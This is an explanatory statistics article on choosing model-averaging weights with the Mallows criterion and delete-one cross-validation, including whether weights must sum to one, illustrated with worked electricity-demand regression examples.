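# Choosing model-averaging weights by Mallows and cross-validation criteria, and whether the weights must sum to one

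## What is model averaging, and how is its error measured?

Model averaging is a method of prediction in statistics and econometrics that combines several models fitted to the same data instead of choosing one. The analyst multiplies each model's prediction by a weight and adds up the results. Two common tools for computing the weights from the data are the Mallows criterion, which adds a penalty for estimated coefficients to the squared residuals, and delete-one cross-validation, which predicts each observation from a fit that leaves it out. Most practitioners allow only non-negative weights that sum to one. Whether the weights must sum to one is less settled, and the answer depends on how much this restriction reduces or increases prediction error.

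The idea goes back to *The Combination of Forecasts*, a 1969 article by Bates and the econometrician Clive Granger, reprinted in Granger (2001). They combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, based the weights on each set's past errors, and found that the combination could have a lower mean squared error than either set alone. They kept the worse forecast because, they wrote, it "nearly always contains some useful independent information". Clemen's (1989) review, *Combining forecasts*, named Reid's work of 1968 and 1969 alongside theirs.

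### The linear model and the combined fit

Suppose a forecaster has 50 months of data on a town's electricity demand. One regression explains demand by temperature and day length. Another adds price, household income, factory output and population. The small regression may leave out a predictor that matters. The large one requires estimating six coefficients, and each estimate carries noise from the data into the forecast. The forecaster cannot be sure which regression is better. The two regressions are the candidate models; in general there are M of them.

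Write y for the vector of n observed outcomes. The linear model is

y = μ + ε,

where μ holds the true mean of each outcome given its predictors, and ε holds errors with mean zero, no correlation and a common variance σ². The forecaster observes y and never μ. No candidate has to be correct. Hansen (2007), in *Least Squares Model Averaging*, let μ depend on infinitely many predictors, so that a regression with finitely many of them is usually only an approximation.

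Least squares picks the coefficients that make the sum of squared residuals as small as possible. If X_m is the matrix of candidate m's k_m predictors, with no predictor a linear combination of the others, the fitted values are P_m y, with

P_m = X_m (X_m′X_m)⁻¹ X_m′.

This is the hat matrix, so named because statisticians mark an estimate with a hat. It projects y onto the k_m-dimensional space of fitted values that candidate m can produce. Projecting a second time changes nothing, so P_m² = P_m. The trace of P_m (the sum of its diagonal entries) equals k_m, the number of coefficients.

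The model average with weight vector w = (w_1, …, w_M) is then

μ̂(w) = Σ w_m P_m y = P(w) y, where P(w) = Σ w_m P_m.

For fixed weights, the average is still linear in y, which simplifies the algebra. But as Hansen pointed out, P(w) is generally not a projection. Applying it twice shrinks some directions more than applying it once.

### Loss, risk, bias and variance

The squared prediction loss is the squared distance between the combined fit and the true mean, L(w) = ‖μ̂(w) − μ‖². It depends on the errors in the sample. The risk R(w) is the expected loss over repeated draws of those errors, with the predictors held fixed. Some papers, such as *Non-nested least-squares model averaging* (Cui and Yang, 2026), divide both the loss and the risk by n. Others, such as *From Model Selection to Model Averaging* (Xu and Zhang, 2022), leave them undivided, as here. Dividing by n does not change which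 weights are best.

To split the risk, substitute y = μ + ε into the combined fit. The estimation error becomes

μ̂(w) − μ = −(I − P(w))μ + P(w)ε,

where I is the identity matrix. The first part is systematic: it is what the average would miss even in noiseless data. The second is noise that the fit has absorbed. Squaring and taking expectations removes the cross term, because ε has mean zero, and leaves

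R(w) = ‖(I − P(w))μ‖² + σ² tr{P(w)²}.

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. For a single candidate they reduce to ‖(I − P_m)μ‖² and σ²k_m, so each extra coefficient costs exactly σ² in variance, however useful or useless its predictor. (With unequal or correlated errors whose covariance matrix is Ω, the variance of a single candidate is tr(P_mΩ) instead.)

Suppose that in the electricity example σ² = 1, the large regression has no bias, and the small one has a squared bias of 4 because it omits four relevant predictors. The small regression then has risk 4 + 2 = 6, and the large one has risk 0 + 6 = 6. Giving each a weight of one half halves the small one's bias, so the squared bias falls from 4 to 1. The trace of P(w)² is ¼·2 + ½·2 + ¼·6 = 3, where the middle term comes from the overlap between the two regressions. The average therefore has risk 1 + 3 = 4, a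 third less than either candidate.

The calculation used the fact that the weights sum to one. For any weights at all,

(I − P(w))μ = Σ w_m (I − P_m)μ + (1 − Σ w_m) μ.

If the weights sum to one, the last term vanishes and the bias of the average is the weighted average of the candidates' biases. Otherwise, the bias also includes a multiple of the mean vector. This can still be worthwhile, since a smaller sum can reduce the variance.

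### From estimating the mean to forecasting

Forecasters care more about the next outcome than about μ, but the two are closely related. Hansen (2008), in *Least-squares forecast averaging*, started from the fact that the best forecast under squared error is the conditional mean, so every practical forecast is an estimate of it. A forecast misses because the estimate of the mean is off and because the new outcome has its own unpredictable error, which adds σ² to the expected squared forecast error whatever the weights.

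The exact version needs an assumption about the predictors. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, separated it into two parts. The predictor values in the sample are not random, and the new outcomes to be forecast occur at exactly those same values, with fresh errors. Under both parts,

expected squared forecast error per observation = σ² + R(w)/n.

Ranking weights by risk is therefore the same as ranking them by forecast error, but the differences in forecast error are proportionally much smaller. With 50 months of data, either regression alone has a forecast error of 1 + 6/50 = 1.12, and the equal-weight average has 1.08. Averaging cuts the risk by a third but the forecast error by under 4 per cent, because σ² makes up most of both forecast errors.

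The second part of the assumption is the doubtful one, since next month's temperature will rarely repeat a past month's. Rosset and Tibshirani proved that when the predictors are random and the forecast is for new values of them, a least-squares regression has an expected error at least as large as at the old values. Both its bias and its variance can grow, and neither can shrink. For p normally distributed predictors they computed the extra variance exactly:

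(σ²p/n) · (p + 1)/(n − p − 1).

In the electricity example, this adds about 0.02 to the large regression's variance of 0.12 and less than 0.003 to the small one's variance of 0.04. With 50 predictors and 100 observations, it adds 0.52 to a variance of 0.50. So the fixed-predictor risk is a good guide when the candidates have few predictors relative to the number of observations, but it understates the error of candidates that have many.

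The first part also fails for time series, because lagged outcomes often serve as predictors. For stationary series, whose statistical properties do not change over time, Hansen showed that forecast error minus σ² is approximately the in-sample mean squared error in estimating μ. His argument assumes that the estimated coefficients are nearly independent of any single observation's predictors, which is reasonable in large samples but less so in small ones.

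### Nested and non-nested candidates

The two electricity regressions are nested, meaning that the larger contains every predictor in the smaller. In a nested list of M candidates, the predictors have an order, and each candidate adds the next predictor or group of predictors to those in the previous candidate. Autoregressions with one lag, two lags and so on have this form, as do polynomials of increasing degree, and in these cases the order is natural. Price, income and factory output have no natural order, so someone has to choose one.

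Non-nested candidates can contain any subsets of the predictors. For example, one regression might use temperature and price, and another day length and income. In *Mallows-type model averaging*, Peng (2025) compared the p nested candidates that p predictors yield in a given order with the 2^p candidates that come from using all subsets. With 20 predictors, there are 20 nested candidates and 1,048,576 subsets.

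For nested candidates, projecting onto the larger space and then the smaller gives the same result as projecting onto the smaller alone, so P_mP_l is the hat matrix of the smaller candidate. The risk then splits into separate terms, one for each added group of predictors. For non-nested candidates, the risk generally doesn't split this way, and it depends on how the spaces overlap. A candidate's own risk can then be a poor guide to its value in the average. Cui and Yang noted that a regression with relatively high risk may still improve a combination if it captures part of μ that the others miss.

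### Four sets of weights

Zou, Vasnev and colleagues (2025) reviewed the commonly used sets of weights that forecasters may choose from in *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging*. Four of these sets matter here. With two candidate models, they can be plotted with w_1 on the horizontal axis and w_2 on the vertical.

With two candidate models, free weights can be any point in the plane. Sum-to-one weights lie on the line through (1, 0) and (0, 1), which extends past both points, so one weight can be negative, as at (2, −1). Box weights can be any point in the square with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Simplex weights lie on the segment of the line inside the square, from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Each end of the segment puts all the weight on one candidate, which is ordinary model selection.

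The simplex lies inside both the box and the sum-to-one set, both of which lie inside the free set. Neither the box nor the sum-to-one set contains the other. With two candidates, the weights (2, −1) sum to one but fall outside the box, and (¼, ½) is in the box but sums to ¾. The same inclusions hold for any number of candidates. With three, the simplex is a triangle instead of a segment, and the box is a cube instead of a square.

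Moving off the line where the weights sum to one changes the overall size of the prediction, not just each regression's share of it. If both regressions predict a demand of 100, any weights that sum to one give 100, but weights of ¼ and ½ give 75.

According to Zou and colleagues, most methods restrict the weights to the simplex. But Granger and Ramanathan used free weights in 1984, and Ando and Li used the box in 2014 for regressions with very many predictors.

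### Oracle weights and the price of a larger set

Within any of these sets, the oracle weights are the ones that minimise R(w). They are called oracle weights because computing them requires knowing μ. Enlarging a set cannot raise the oracle risk, since every weight vector in the smaller set is still available. With oracle weights, averaging over the simplex therefore does no worse than using the best single candidate. Likewise, the oracle risk of the box is no higher than that of the simplex. This argument does not rank the box against the sum-to-one set, because neither contains the other.

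In the electricity example, suppose the part of μ that temperature and day length explain has squared length 6. The best weights in each set are then as follows.

| Weight set | Condition | Oracle weights (small, large) | Oracle risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | each at least 0, sum equal to 1 | ½, ½ | 4 |
| Sum-to-one | sum equal to 1 | ½, ½ | 4 |
| Box | each between 0 and 1 | ¼, ½ | 3.5 |
| Free | none | ¼, ½ | 3.5 |

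Dropping the sum rule lowers the oracle risk by an eighth. Allowing negative weights as well doesn't lower it further in this case, but it can in others. For example, if the first two predictors explained a squared length of only 1, the best free weights would be −⅙ and ½, which fall outside the box because one is negative. Xu and Zhang asked whether moving from the simplex to the box reduces the risk substantially or negligibly in large samples. Knowing that the box contains the simplex is not enough to answer this.

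The forecaster does not know the oracle weights and must estimate them, usually from the same y that produced the fits. Once the weights depend on y, the split into squared bias and variance above no longer gives the expected error. Error is then measured by the expected loss with the estimated weights, which includes the randomness of the weights. This expected loss equals the oracle risk of the chosen set plus an excess due to estimation. In the example, dropping the sum-to-one constraint lowers the expected loss only if it raises that excess by less than 0.5, half the variance of a single error.

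The excess may matter in practice. Elliott (2011), in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, observed that the simple average has often done better in practice than the theoretically optimal combination. The usual explanation is estimation error, which requires the gains from optimal weights to be small enough for that error to cancel them. In his work on forecasts, Hansen warned that choosing weights by the Mallows criterion without the non-negativity condition can lead to "terrible empirical performance". For nested candidates, Peng (2023), in *Model averaging*, dropped both the requirement that weights sum to one and the ban on negative weights, but kept the total weight on each candidate and all larger ones between 0 and 1. He found that this looser set could bring significant benefits under certain conditions, and that the downside could be controlled.

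## How does the Mallows criterion choose the weights?

The oracle weights depend on μ, which the forecaster never observes. The forecaster can instead compute the Mallows criterion, which estimates the risk for any weight vector. Mallows model averaging uses the weights that minimize this estimate. The criterion began as a way to compare single regressions.

### Mallows's Cp

Squared residuals cannot settle how many predictors a regression should have, because adding a predictor never increases them. The statistician Colin Mallows arrived at a correction after discussions with Cuthbert Daniel around Christmas 1963, and he chose the letter C in Daniel's honour. Mallows (1973), in *Some Comments on Cp*, defined the statistic for a regression with p coefficients as

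Cp = RSS/σ̂² − n + 2p,

where RSS is the sum of squared residuals and σ̂² is an estimate of the error variance. Cp estimates the regression's risk divided by σ². If the regression omits nothing that matters, RSS is about (n − p)σ² and Cp is about p. A useless extra predictor lowers RSS/σ̂² by about 1 and raises 2p by 2, so on average it makes Cp worse by 1.

Mallows meant analysts to plot Cp against p and examine the whole plot. He did not recommend simply choosing the regression with the lowest Cp. When the predictors are uncorrelated, that rule keeps each predictor whose squared t-statistic exceeds 2. He calculated that, in large samples, if all the true coefficients are 1.88 standard errors from zero, the rule's expected squared error is 65 per cent higher than that of keeping every predictor. The rule does badly when many subsets of predictors have similar values of Cp, which can easily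 happen. In one data set with ten predictors, 39 of the 58 subsets he considered passed a test of adequacy.

Close competition between models is also a reason to average them. Mallows's article already contained the formula needed, although he did not apply it to model averages. He extended Cp to any estimate that is linear in y by replacing p with the trace of the matrix that turns y into fitted values. His main example was ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients towards zero. A model average with fixed weights is also linear in y, so the same formula applies.

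### From one model to a weight vector

The trace of P(w) is Σ w_m k_m, because the trace of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the traces. Hansen called this the effective number of parameters. In the electricity example, equal weights on regressions with two and six coefficients give an effective number of four. His 2007 criterion is

C(w) = ‖y − Σ w_m P_m y‖² + 2σ² Σ w_m k_m.

If all the weight is on candidate m, then C(w) = RSS_m + 2σ²k_m, which equals σ²(Cp + n) when Cp uses the same variance. The criterion therefore ranks single candidates as Cp does, and it also ranks every mixture of them. Mallows model averaging (MMA) minimises C(w) over the simplex.

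Blaker combined two regression models this way in 1999, before Hansen, according to Peng, Li and Yang (2023) in *On optimality of Mallows model averaging*. Hansen handled any number of nested models. Wan, Zhang and Zou (2010), in *Least squares model averaging by Mallows criterion*, questioned his assumption that the models are nested, which the formula itself does not need.

### Why the criterion estimates the risk

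The residuals differ from the errors by the estimation error of the combined fit:

y − μ̂(w) = ε − (μ̂(w) − μ).

Squaring both sides gives

‖y − μ̂(w)‖² = ‖μ̂(w) − μ‖² + ‖ε‖² − 2ε′(μ̂(w) − μ).

The first term on the right is the loss, whose expected value is R(w). The second has expected value nσ². For the third, recall that μ̂(w) − μ = −(I − P(w))μ + P(w)ε. The part with μ averages to zero because ε has mean zero, which leaves the expected value of ε′P(w)ε. Written out, this is a sum of products ε_iε_j, each multiplied by an entry of P(w). Products of two different errors average to zero and each squared error averages to σ², so only the diagonal entries count:

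E[ε′P(w)ε] = σ² tr P(w) = σ² Σ w_m k_m.

Putting the three terms together,

E‖y − μ̂(w)‖² = R(w) + nσ² − 2σ² Σ w_m k_m.

Squared residuals are too small on average because least squares has fitted part of the noise, and they are smaller the more parameters the average effectively has. The penalty in the criterion adds back exactly the missing amount, so

E[C(w)] = R(w) + nσ².

The constant nσ² is the same for all weights and does not affect which are best.

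This derivation does not use the sum or signs of the weights, so although Hansen stated the result for weights in the simplex, it holds for any fixed w. In the electricity example, with n = 50 and σ² = 1, the expected criterion is 54 at the best simplex weights (½, ½) and 53.5 at the best free weights (¼, ½). The difference of 0.5 equals the difference in risk. The Mallows criterion itself therefore gives no reason to make the weights sum to one.

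The derivation requires uncorrelated errors with a common variance. If their covariance matrix is Ω, the expected value of ε′P(w)ε becomes tr(P(w)Ω), which a parameter count no longer measures. Zhuang, Lv and Li (2026), in *Spatially Varying Coefficient Mallows Model Averaging*, wrote the penalty in the general form 2 tr(P(w)Ω), but their model has independent errors with a common variance, so the penalty reduces to 2σ² tr P(w). Peng noted that replacing the factor of 2 with a larger one, such as 2 log n, tends to give a more parsimonious average, but the criterion is then no longer an unbiased estimate of the risk plus a constant.

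The most important condition is that w is fixed. For any fixed w, C(w) is too high in some samples and too low in others. Minimising C(w) tends to select weights for which it is too low. On average, the minimum of C(w) is no higher than the oracle risk plus nσ², even when the selected weights have a larger loss than the oracle weights. A larger set of weights gives more chances to select weights for which C(w) is too low. Unbiasedness alone therefore does not show that the minimising weights are good, and theorems on their optimality need further arguments.

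### Solving for the weights

Let F be the n × M matrix whose columns are the candidates' fitted values P_m y, and let k be the vector of parameter counts. The criterion is then a quadratic function of the weights:

C(w) = w′F′Fw − 2w′(F′y − σ²k) + y′y.

With free weights, setting the derivative to zero gives the solution that Zou and colleagues reported:

w = (F′F)⁻¹(F′y − σ²k).

Without σ²k, this would be an ordinary least-squares regression of y on the candidates' fits. Granger and Ramanathan ran such a regression on past forecasts, each made before its outcome was known. In-sample fits, however, are computed from the same y. If the candidates are nested, regressing y on their fits always puts a weight of 1 on the largest and 0 on the rest, because the largest candidate's residuals are uncorrelated with every fit. The term σ²k corrects this by penalizing each candidate by σ² per parameter.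 For nested candidates, only this penalty moves weight away from the largest model.

The formula requires F′F to have an inverse. If some fits are nearly linear combinations of others, the inverse has very large entries, and the weights can be huge and of opposite signs. This is one likely source of the poor performance that Hansen warned of without the non-negativity condition. The problem is worse when the dependence is exact, as with three regressions, one on temperature, one on price and one on both. Their fits lie in a two-dimensional space, so some combination of them is zero. Adding any multiple of that combination's coefficients to the weights leaves the average unchanged. But if temperature and price are correlated, it generally changes the effective number of parameters, and the criterion can then fall without limit. The risk of a fixed weight vector is never negative, so the criterion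 can be a very misleading estimate of risk when the weights depend on the data.

For weights that must sum to one but may be negative, a formula also exists:

w_sum = w_free + c(F′F)⁻¹1,

where 1 is a vector of ones and the number c makes the total equal one. For box or simplex weights, Zou and colleagues pointed out that there is generally no formula, because the forecaster does not know in advance which weights will end up at a limit. The problem is then a quadratic programme: the minimisation of a quadratic function subject to linear equations and inequalities. Standard software solves it quickly. The program needs only F′F, F′y, k and σ², so 20 candidates require a 20 × 20 matrix however long the sample is.

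Hansen observed that with a moderately large number of candidates, a typical solution gives many of them zero weight. Weight vectors with equal values of the criterion form ellipsoids around the unconstrained solution. (With the sum rule, the same is true within the set of sum-to-one weights.) Similar candidates often receive weights of opposite signs when negative weights are allowed, which puts the centre of the ellipsoids outside the simplex. The best point in the simplex is then on its boundary, where at least one weight is zero. A candidate's weight stays at zero if moving a little weight to it from the others would improve the fit by less than it adds to the penalty.

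Two nested candidates show this most simply. Let d be the number of parameters that the larger adds and S the squared distance between the two fits. The simplex solution gives the larger candidate the weight

w_large = 1 − σ²d/S, or zero if this is negative.

The oracle weight on the larger candidate is B/(B + σ²d), where B is the amount by which that candidate reduces squared bias. Since S has expected value B + σ²d, the Mallows weight (S − σ²d)/S replaces the numerator and denominator of the oracle weight with unbiased estimates. If σ² is estimated from the larger candidate, S/(σ̂²d) is the usual F-statistic for testing the added predictors, and the weight is 1 − 1/F. The larger candidate thus gets no weight when F is below 1, half when F is 2, and three quarters when F is 4. Choosing a single model by Cp would instead move all the weight to the larger candidate once F exceeds 2.

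### An example from data to weights

Suppose the forecaster has eight months of data on electricity demand, measured as a deviation from its usual level. One predictor is 1 in cold months and −1 in mild ones. The other is 1 when factories are busy and −1 when they are not. The small regression uses only the weather predictor, the large one uses both, and neither has an intercept.

| Month | Weather | Factories | Demand y | Small fit | Large fit |
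|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −1 | 1 | −1.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 7 | −1 | −1 | −1.5 | −1 | −1.5 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −1.5 | −1 | −1.5 |

Least squares gives a coefficient of 1 for the weather and ½ for factories. The sum of squared residuals is 8 for the small regression and 6 for the large one. With 8 observations and two coefficients, the large regression has 8 − 2 = 6 residual degrees of freedom, so the variance estimate is σ̂² = 6/6 = 1. The two regressions therefore tie on Cp, which is 8 + 2 = 10 for the small one and 6 + 4 = 10 for the large one.

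With the sum rule, write w for the weight on the large regression and 1 − w for the weight on the small one. The squared distance between the fits is 2, and the criterion becomes

C = 10 − 2w + 2w².

Its minimum is at w = ½, where C = 9.5. The weights are (½, ½), which also satisfy the simplex constraint.

Without the sum rule, the forecaster needs the products of the fits with each other and with y:

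F′F = [8, 8; 8, 10], F′y = (8, 10), k = (1, 2).

Subtracting σ̂²k from F′y leaves (7, 8), and solving the two equations

8w_1 + 8w_2 = 7
8w_1 + 10w_2 = 8

gives weights of ⅜ and ½, which sum to ⅞. Both are between 0 and 1, so they are also the best box weights. The squared residuals are 6.625 and the penalty is 2(⅜ + 1) = 2.75, for a total of C = 9.375.

For a cold month with busy factories, the small regression predicts 1 and the large one predicts 1.5. The sum-to-one average predicts 1.25, and the free average predicts 1.125. Dropping the sum rule here leaves the weight on the large regression unchanged and shrinks the contribution of the weather by an eighth. It also lowers the minimum of the criterion by 0.125. This is not evidence that the free weights forecast better, because the minimum cannot rise when the allowed weights still include all those that sum to one.

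Software written for the simplex can give the wrong weights when someone removes the sum rule. Hansen computed the squared residuals of the average as w′ê′êw, where ê holds the candidates' residuals side by side. As he noted in 2008, this is correct only when the weights sum to one. Otherwise the residual of the average also contains (1 − Σ w_m)y, which this expression omits. If the forecaster uses this expression in the criterion and minimises over the box, the answer is always w = 0, a prediction of zero every month, because both terms of the criterion are zero there and neither can be negative. The version with F and y is correct for all weights.

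### Estimating the error variance

The forecaster doesn't know σ² and has to estimate it. Hansen suggested using a large candidate with K coefficients:

σ̂² = ‖y − P_K y‖²/(n − K).

The variance estimate has expected value σ² + ‖(I − P_K)μ‖²/(n − K). If this candidate captures all of μ, the estimate is unbiased, and so is the criterion that uses it. If the candidate is poor, the part of μ it misses is counted as noise, and the estimate is too high on average. The penalty is then too heavy and moves weight towards small models, even when larger ones are needed.

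In the eight-month example, a variance estimate σ̂² of 2 instead of 1 would change the sum-to-one weights from (½, ½) to (1, 0) and the free weights from (⅜, ½) to (¾, 0). An estimate of ½ would make them (¼, ¾) and (3/16, ¾). With sum-to-one weights, an error in σ̂² only shifts weight between the candidates, because adding the same number to every k_m doesn't change the weights. With free weights, the error also changes the total, here from 15/16 at the low estimate to ¾ at the high one, so the overall size of the forecast depends on a good variance estimate.

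Adding predictors to the largest model reduces the bias in σ̂² from omitted predictors but leaves fewer degrees of freedom for estimating the variance. With normally distributed errors and no bias, the standard deviation of σ̂² is σ²√(2/(n − K)). For 50 observations, this is 0.21σ² when K = 6 and 0.63σ² when K = 45. When K = n, the model fits the data perfectly, so σ̂², the residual sum of squares divided by n − K, becomes zero divided by zero. Hansen proved that σ̂² converges to σ² if K grows with the sample while K/n goes to zero.

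Peng and colleagues measured both problems in a single bound. Let B_K be the squared length of the part of μ that the model misses. Up to a constant, the mean squared error of σ̂² is at most the largest of

1/(n − K), B_K/(n − K)² and B_K²/(n − K)².

The first comes from having few observations to spare, and the last is the squared bias. In their bound on the risk of MMA, the error in σ̂² is multiplied by the size of the largest candidate, so a bad variance estimate does the most harm when some candidates have nearly as many coefficients as there are observations. For that case, they proposed estimating σ² from a model whose number of coefficients is a fixed fraction of n, such as half, while still averaging over the larger models. If the mean is a smooth function of one predictor, σ² can instead be estimated by sorting the observations by that predictor and taking half the average squared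 difference between neighbouring outcomes. This requires no model because neighbours have nearly the same mean, so the difference between them is almost entirely noise.

### Forecasting one step ahead

In 2008, Hansen proposed using the Mallows weights to combine forecasts. Each nested candidate is fitted to the full sample and used to forecast the next outcome from the latest predictors, and the weights are then applied to these forecasts. Unlike Bates and Granger's method, this requires no record of past forecast errors.

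Time dependence breaks the derivation of unbiasedness. When last month's demand helps to predict this month's, the matrix of predictors contains past outcomes and therefore past errors. P(w) is then random and related to ε, so σ² tr P(w) need not be the exact expected value of ε′P(w)ε. To see why it is still approximately right in long series, write the term for one candidate as

ε′P_m ε = (X_m′ε/√n)′ (X_m′X_m/n)⁻¹ (X_m′ε/√n).

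In a stationary series, X_m′X_m/n converges to a fixed matrix Q as the sample grows. If each error has variance σ² and is unpredictable from the past, the vector X_m′ε/√n has covariance matrix σ²Q. The expected value then approaches σ² tr(Q⁻¹Q) = σ²k_m, the same value as before.

Hansen proved the corresponding result for the average, assuming that the weights and the number of candidates stay fixed as n grows. The criterion is then an approximately unbiased estimate of the in-sample error, which approximates the forecast error in excess of σ². His theorem does not cover a forecaster who considers more lags as the series gets longer. Hansen also conjectured, but did not prove, that the chosen weights are optimal for dependent data.

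The argument also depends on forecasting only one step ahead. When a forecaster predicts demand three months ahead every month, consecutive forecast errors share some of the same shocks and are correlated. Hansen (2010), in *Multi-Step Forecast Model Selection*, found that the bias of the squared residuals then depends on the long-run variance of the forecast model, which accounts for these correlations. The standard Mallows penalty is wrong for such forecasts because it is proportional to the number of parameters, and the bias generally is not.

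## How does delete-one cross-validation choose the weights?

Unlike the Mallows criterion, delete-one cross-validation does not need an estimate of σ² or assume that every error has that variance. The forecaster removes one observation, fits every candidate to the rest, predicts the missing outcome, and repeats this for each observation. The error in an outcome cannot affect the fits that predict it, so the squared prediction errors need no penalty.

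In *Jackknife model averaging*, Hansen and Racine (2012) chose the weights that minimise the squared errors of the combined delete-one predictions. "Jackknife" is an older name for leaving out one observation at a time. Jackknife model averaging (JMA) normally keeps the weights in the simplex. Wolpert (1992) and Breiman (1996) had already proposed weights based on cross-validation. Hansen and Racine noted that both had supported the idea with simulations but no theory.

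### The leverage shortcut

Write ỹ_mi for candidate m's prediction of y_i from the other n − 1 observations, and ẽ_mi = y_i − ỹ_mi for the delete-one residual. With 50 months and 20 candidates, computing these directly takes 1,000 regressions. For least squares, 20 are enough, because

ẽ_mi = ê_mi / (1 − h_mi).

Here ê_mi is the ordinary residual, and the leverage h_mi is the i-th diagonal entry of the hat matrix P_m. If y_i rises by 1, its fitted value rises by h_mi. The leverages lie between 0 and 1 and add up to k_m.

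Hansen (2014), in *Nonparametric Sieve Regression*, proved the formula with matrix algebra, but there is a shorter argument. Replace y_i by its delete-one prediction ỹ_mi and fit the candidate to all n observations. The altered point lies exactly on the delete-one fit, so that fit still has the smallest sum of squared residuals, and the fitted value at i is ỹ_mi. But changing y_i to ỹ_mi must also change the original fitted value ŷ_mi by h_mi times the change in the outcome:

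ỹ_mi = ŷ_mi − h_mi(y_i − ỹ_mi).

Subtracting both sides from y_i gives ẽ_mi = ê_mi + h_mi ẽ_mi, which rearranges to the formula.

The formula fails when a leverage equals 1. This happens, for example, if a predictor is nonzero in only one month, since the other months then contain no information about its coefficient. Leverages near 1 can let a single observation dominate the choice of weights, since a leverage of 0.9 multiplies the squared residual by 100.

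In the eight-month electricity example, every month has a leverage of ⅛ in the small regression and ¼ in the large one. The delete-one residuals are therefore the ordinary residuals multiplied by 8/7 in the small regression and 4/3 in the large one.

| Month | Demand y | Small residual | Small delete-one prediction | Large residual | Large delete-one prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.79 | 1 | 1.17 |
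| 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.07 | −1 | 1.83 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.93 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 4 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 1.21 | −1 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.21 | 1 | −0.83 |
| 6 | −1.5 | −0.5 | −0.93 | −1 | −0.17 |
| 7 | −1.5 | −0.5 | −0.93 | 0 | −1.50 |
| 8 | −1.5 | −0.5 | −0.93 | 0 | −1.50 |

Refitting the small regression without month 1 confirms the first row. The weather coefficient falls from 1 to 5.5/7, or 0.79, which is also the prediction for that month.

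### Where the sum rule enters

The error of the combined delete-one prediction is

y − Σ w_m ỹ_m = Σ w_m ẽ_m + (1 − Σ w_m) y.

If the weights sum to one, the last term vanishes, a step that Zulj, Jin and Magnusson (2024), in *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators*, wrote out. The criterion is then

CV(w) = w′Sw,

where S is the M × M matrix with entries ẽ_m′ẽ_l. Its diagonal holds each candidate's own cross-validation score, and the other entries measure how far two candidates make the same errors. If negative weights are allowed, the solution is S⁻¹1/(1′S⁻¹1), where 1 is a vector of ones. The simplex again needs quadratic programming. Hansen also gave a simple approximation: compute the sum-to-one weights, drop the candidate with the most negative weight, and repeat until none is negative.

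Because of the off-diagonal entries, the weights do not have to follow the ranking of the scores. Hansen simulated 200 observations around a sine curve and fitted six splines (curves made of smoothly joined polynomial pieces) with zero to five joins.

| Joins | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score per observation | 0.955 | 0.735 | 0.717 | 0.722 | 0.720 | 0.718 |
| JMA weight | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.46 |

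The spline with five joins received the largest weight, although the spline with two joins had a slightly better score. The spline with one join received a weight of 0.17, while two splines with better scores than it received zero weight.

Without the sum rule, the term in y remains and the criterion is

CV(w) = ‖y − F̃w‖²,

where the columns of F̃ are the candidates' delete-one predictions. Minimising it over free weights is an ordinary regression of y on those predictions, without an intercept:

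w = (F̃′F̃)⁻¹F̃′y.

Delete-one cross-validation uses Granger and Ramanathan's regression, with delete-one predictions in place of past forecasts. Unlike a regression on in-sample fits, it does not automatically give all the weight to the largest nested candidate. Hansen and Racine pointed out that the JMA weights solve the same regression when the weights must be non-negative and sum to one. Ando and Li minimised the same criterion with each weight between zero and one, but without requiring the weights to sum to one. As with the Mallows criterion, the version of the criterion written in residuals is correct only if the weights sum to one.

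In the eight-month example, the diagonal entries of S are 10.45 for the small regression and 10.67 for the large one, and the off-diagonal entry is 9.14. The two criteria choose these weights:

| Weight set | Mallows (small, large) | Delete-one (small, large) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum-to-one | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.54, 0.46 |
| Free | 0.38, 0.50 | 0.40, 0.45 |

All four pairs of weights lie between 0 and 1, so the first row also gives the simplex weights and the second row the box weights. Because cross-validation evaluates fits to seven months instead of eight, it gives the large regression less weight. With σ² = 1, fitting to seven months raises the variance of the large regression's predictions from 2 to 2.67 and the variance of the small regression's from 1 to 1.14. Dropping the sum rule lowers the criterion's minimum from 9.85 to 9.66, but as with Mallows, this is not evidence of better forecasts.

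### Errors with unequal variances

Electricity demand may be harder to predict in cold months than in mild ones. Suppose the errors are uncorrelated but error i has its own variance σ_i². Each delete-one prediction is linear in the outcomes, so the combined predictions are P̃(w)y for some matrix P̃(w). Its diagonal entries are all zero, because y_i plays no part in its own prediction. Expanding the square as for the Mallows criterion gives

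E[CV(w)] = R̃(w) + Σ σ_i² − 2E[ε′P̃(w)ε],

where R̃(w) is the risk of the combined delete-one predictions. The last expectation is the sum of σ_i² times the diagonal entries, which is zero whatever the variances are. Hansen and Racine therefore described cross-validation as a Mallows criterion that needs no penalty. The result holds for any fixed weights, whatever their sum.

For ordinary fits, the diagonal is not zero. The correct penalty for candidate m is 2Σ h_mi σ_i², and

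Σ h_mi σ_i² = k_m σ̄² + Σ (h_mi − k_m/n)(σ_i² − σ̄²),

where σ̄² is the average variance. The standard Mallows penalty includes only the first term. It is still correct if leverage and error variance are uncorrelated across observations, as they are in the eight-month example, where all leverages are equal. If the errors are most variable where leverage is high, the penalty is too small. Hansen noted that Andrews had shown in 1991 that the Mallows criterion can lose its large-sample optimality for choosing a single model when variances are unequal.

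The drawback of cross-validation is that it estimates R̃(w), the risk of fits to n − 1 observations, instead of R(w). Hansen and Racine assumed that the largest leverage goes to zero as the sample grows, which makes the ratio of the two risks go to one.

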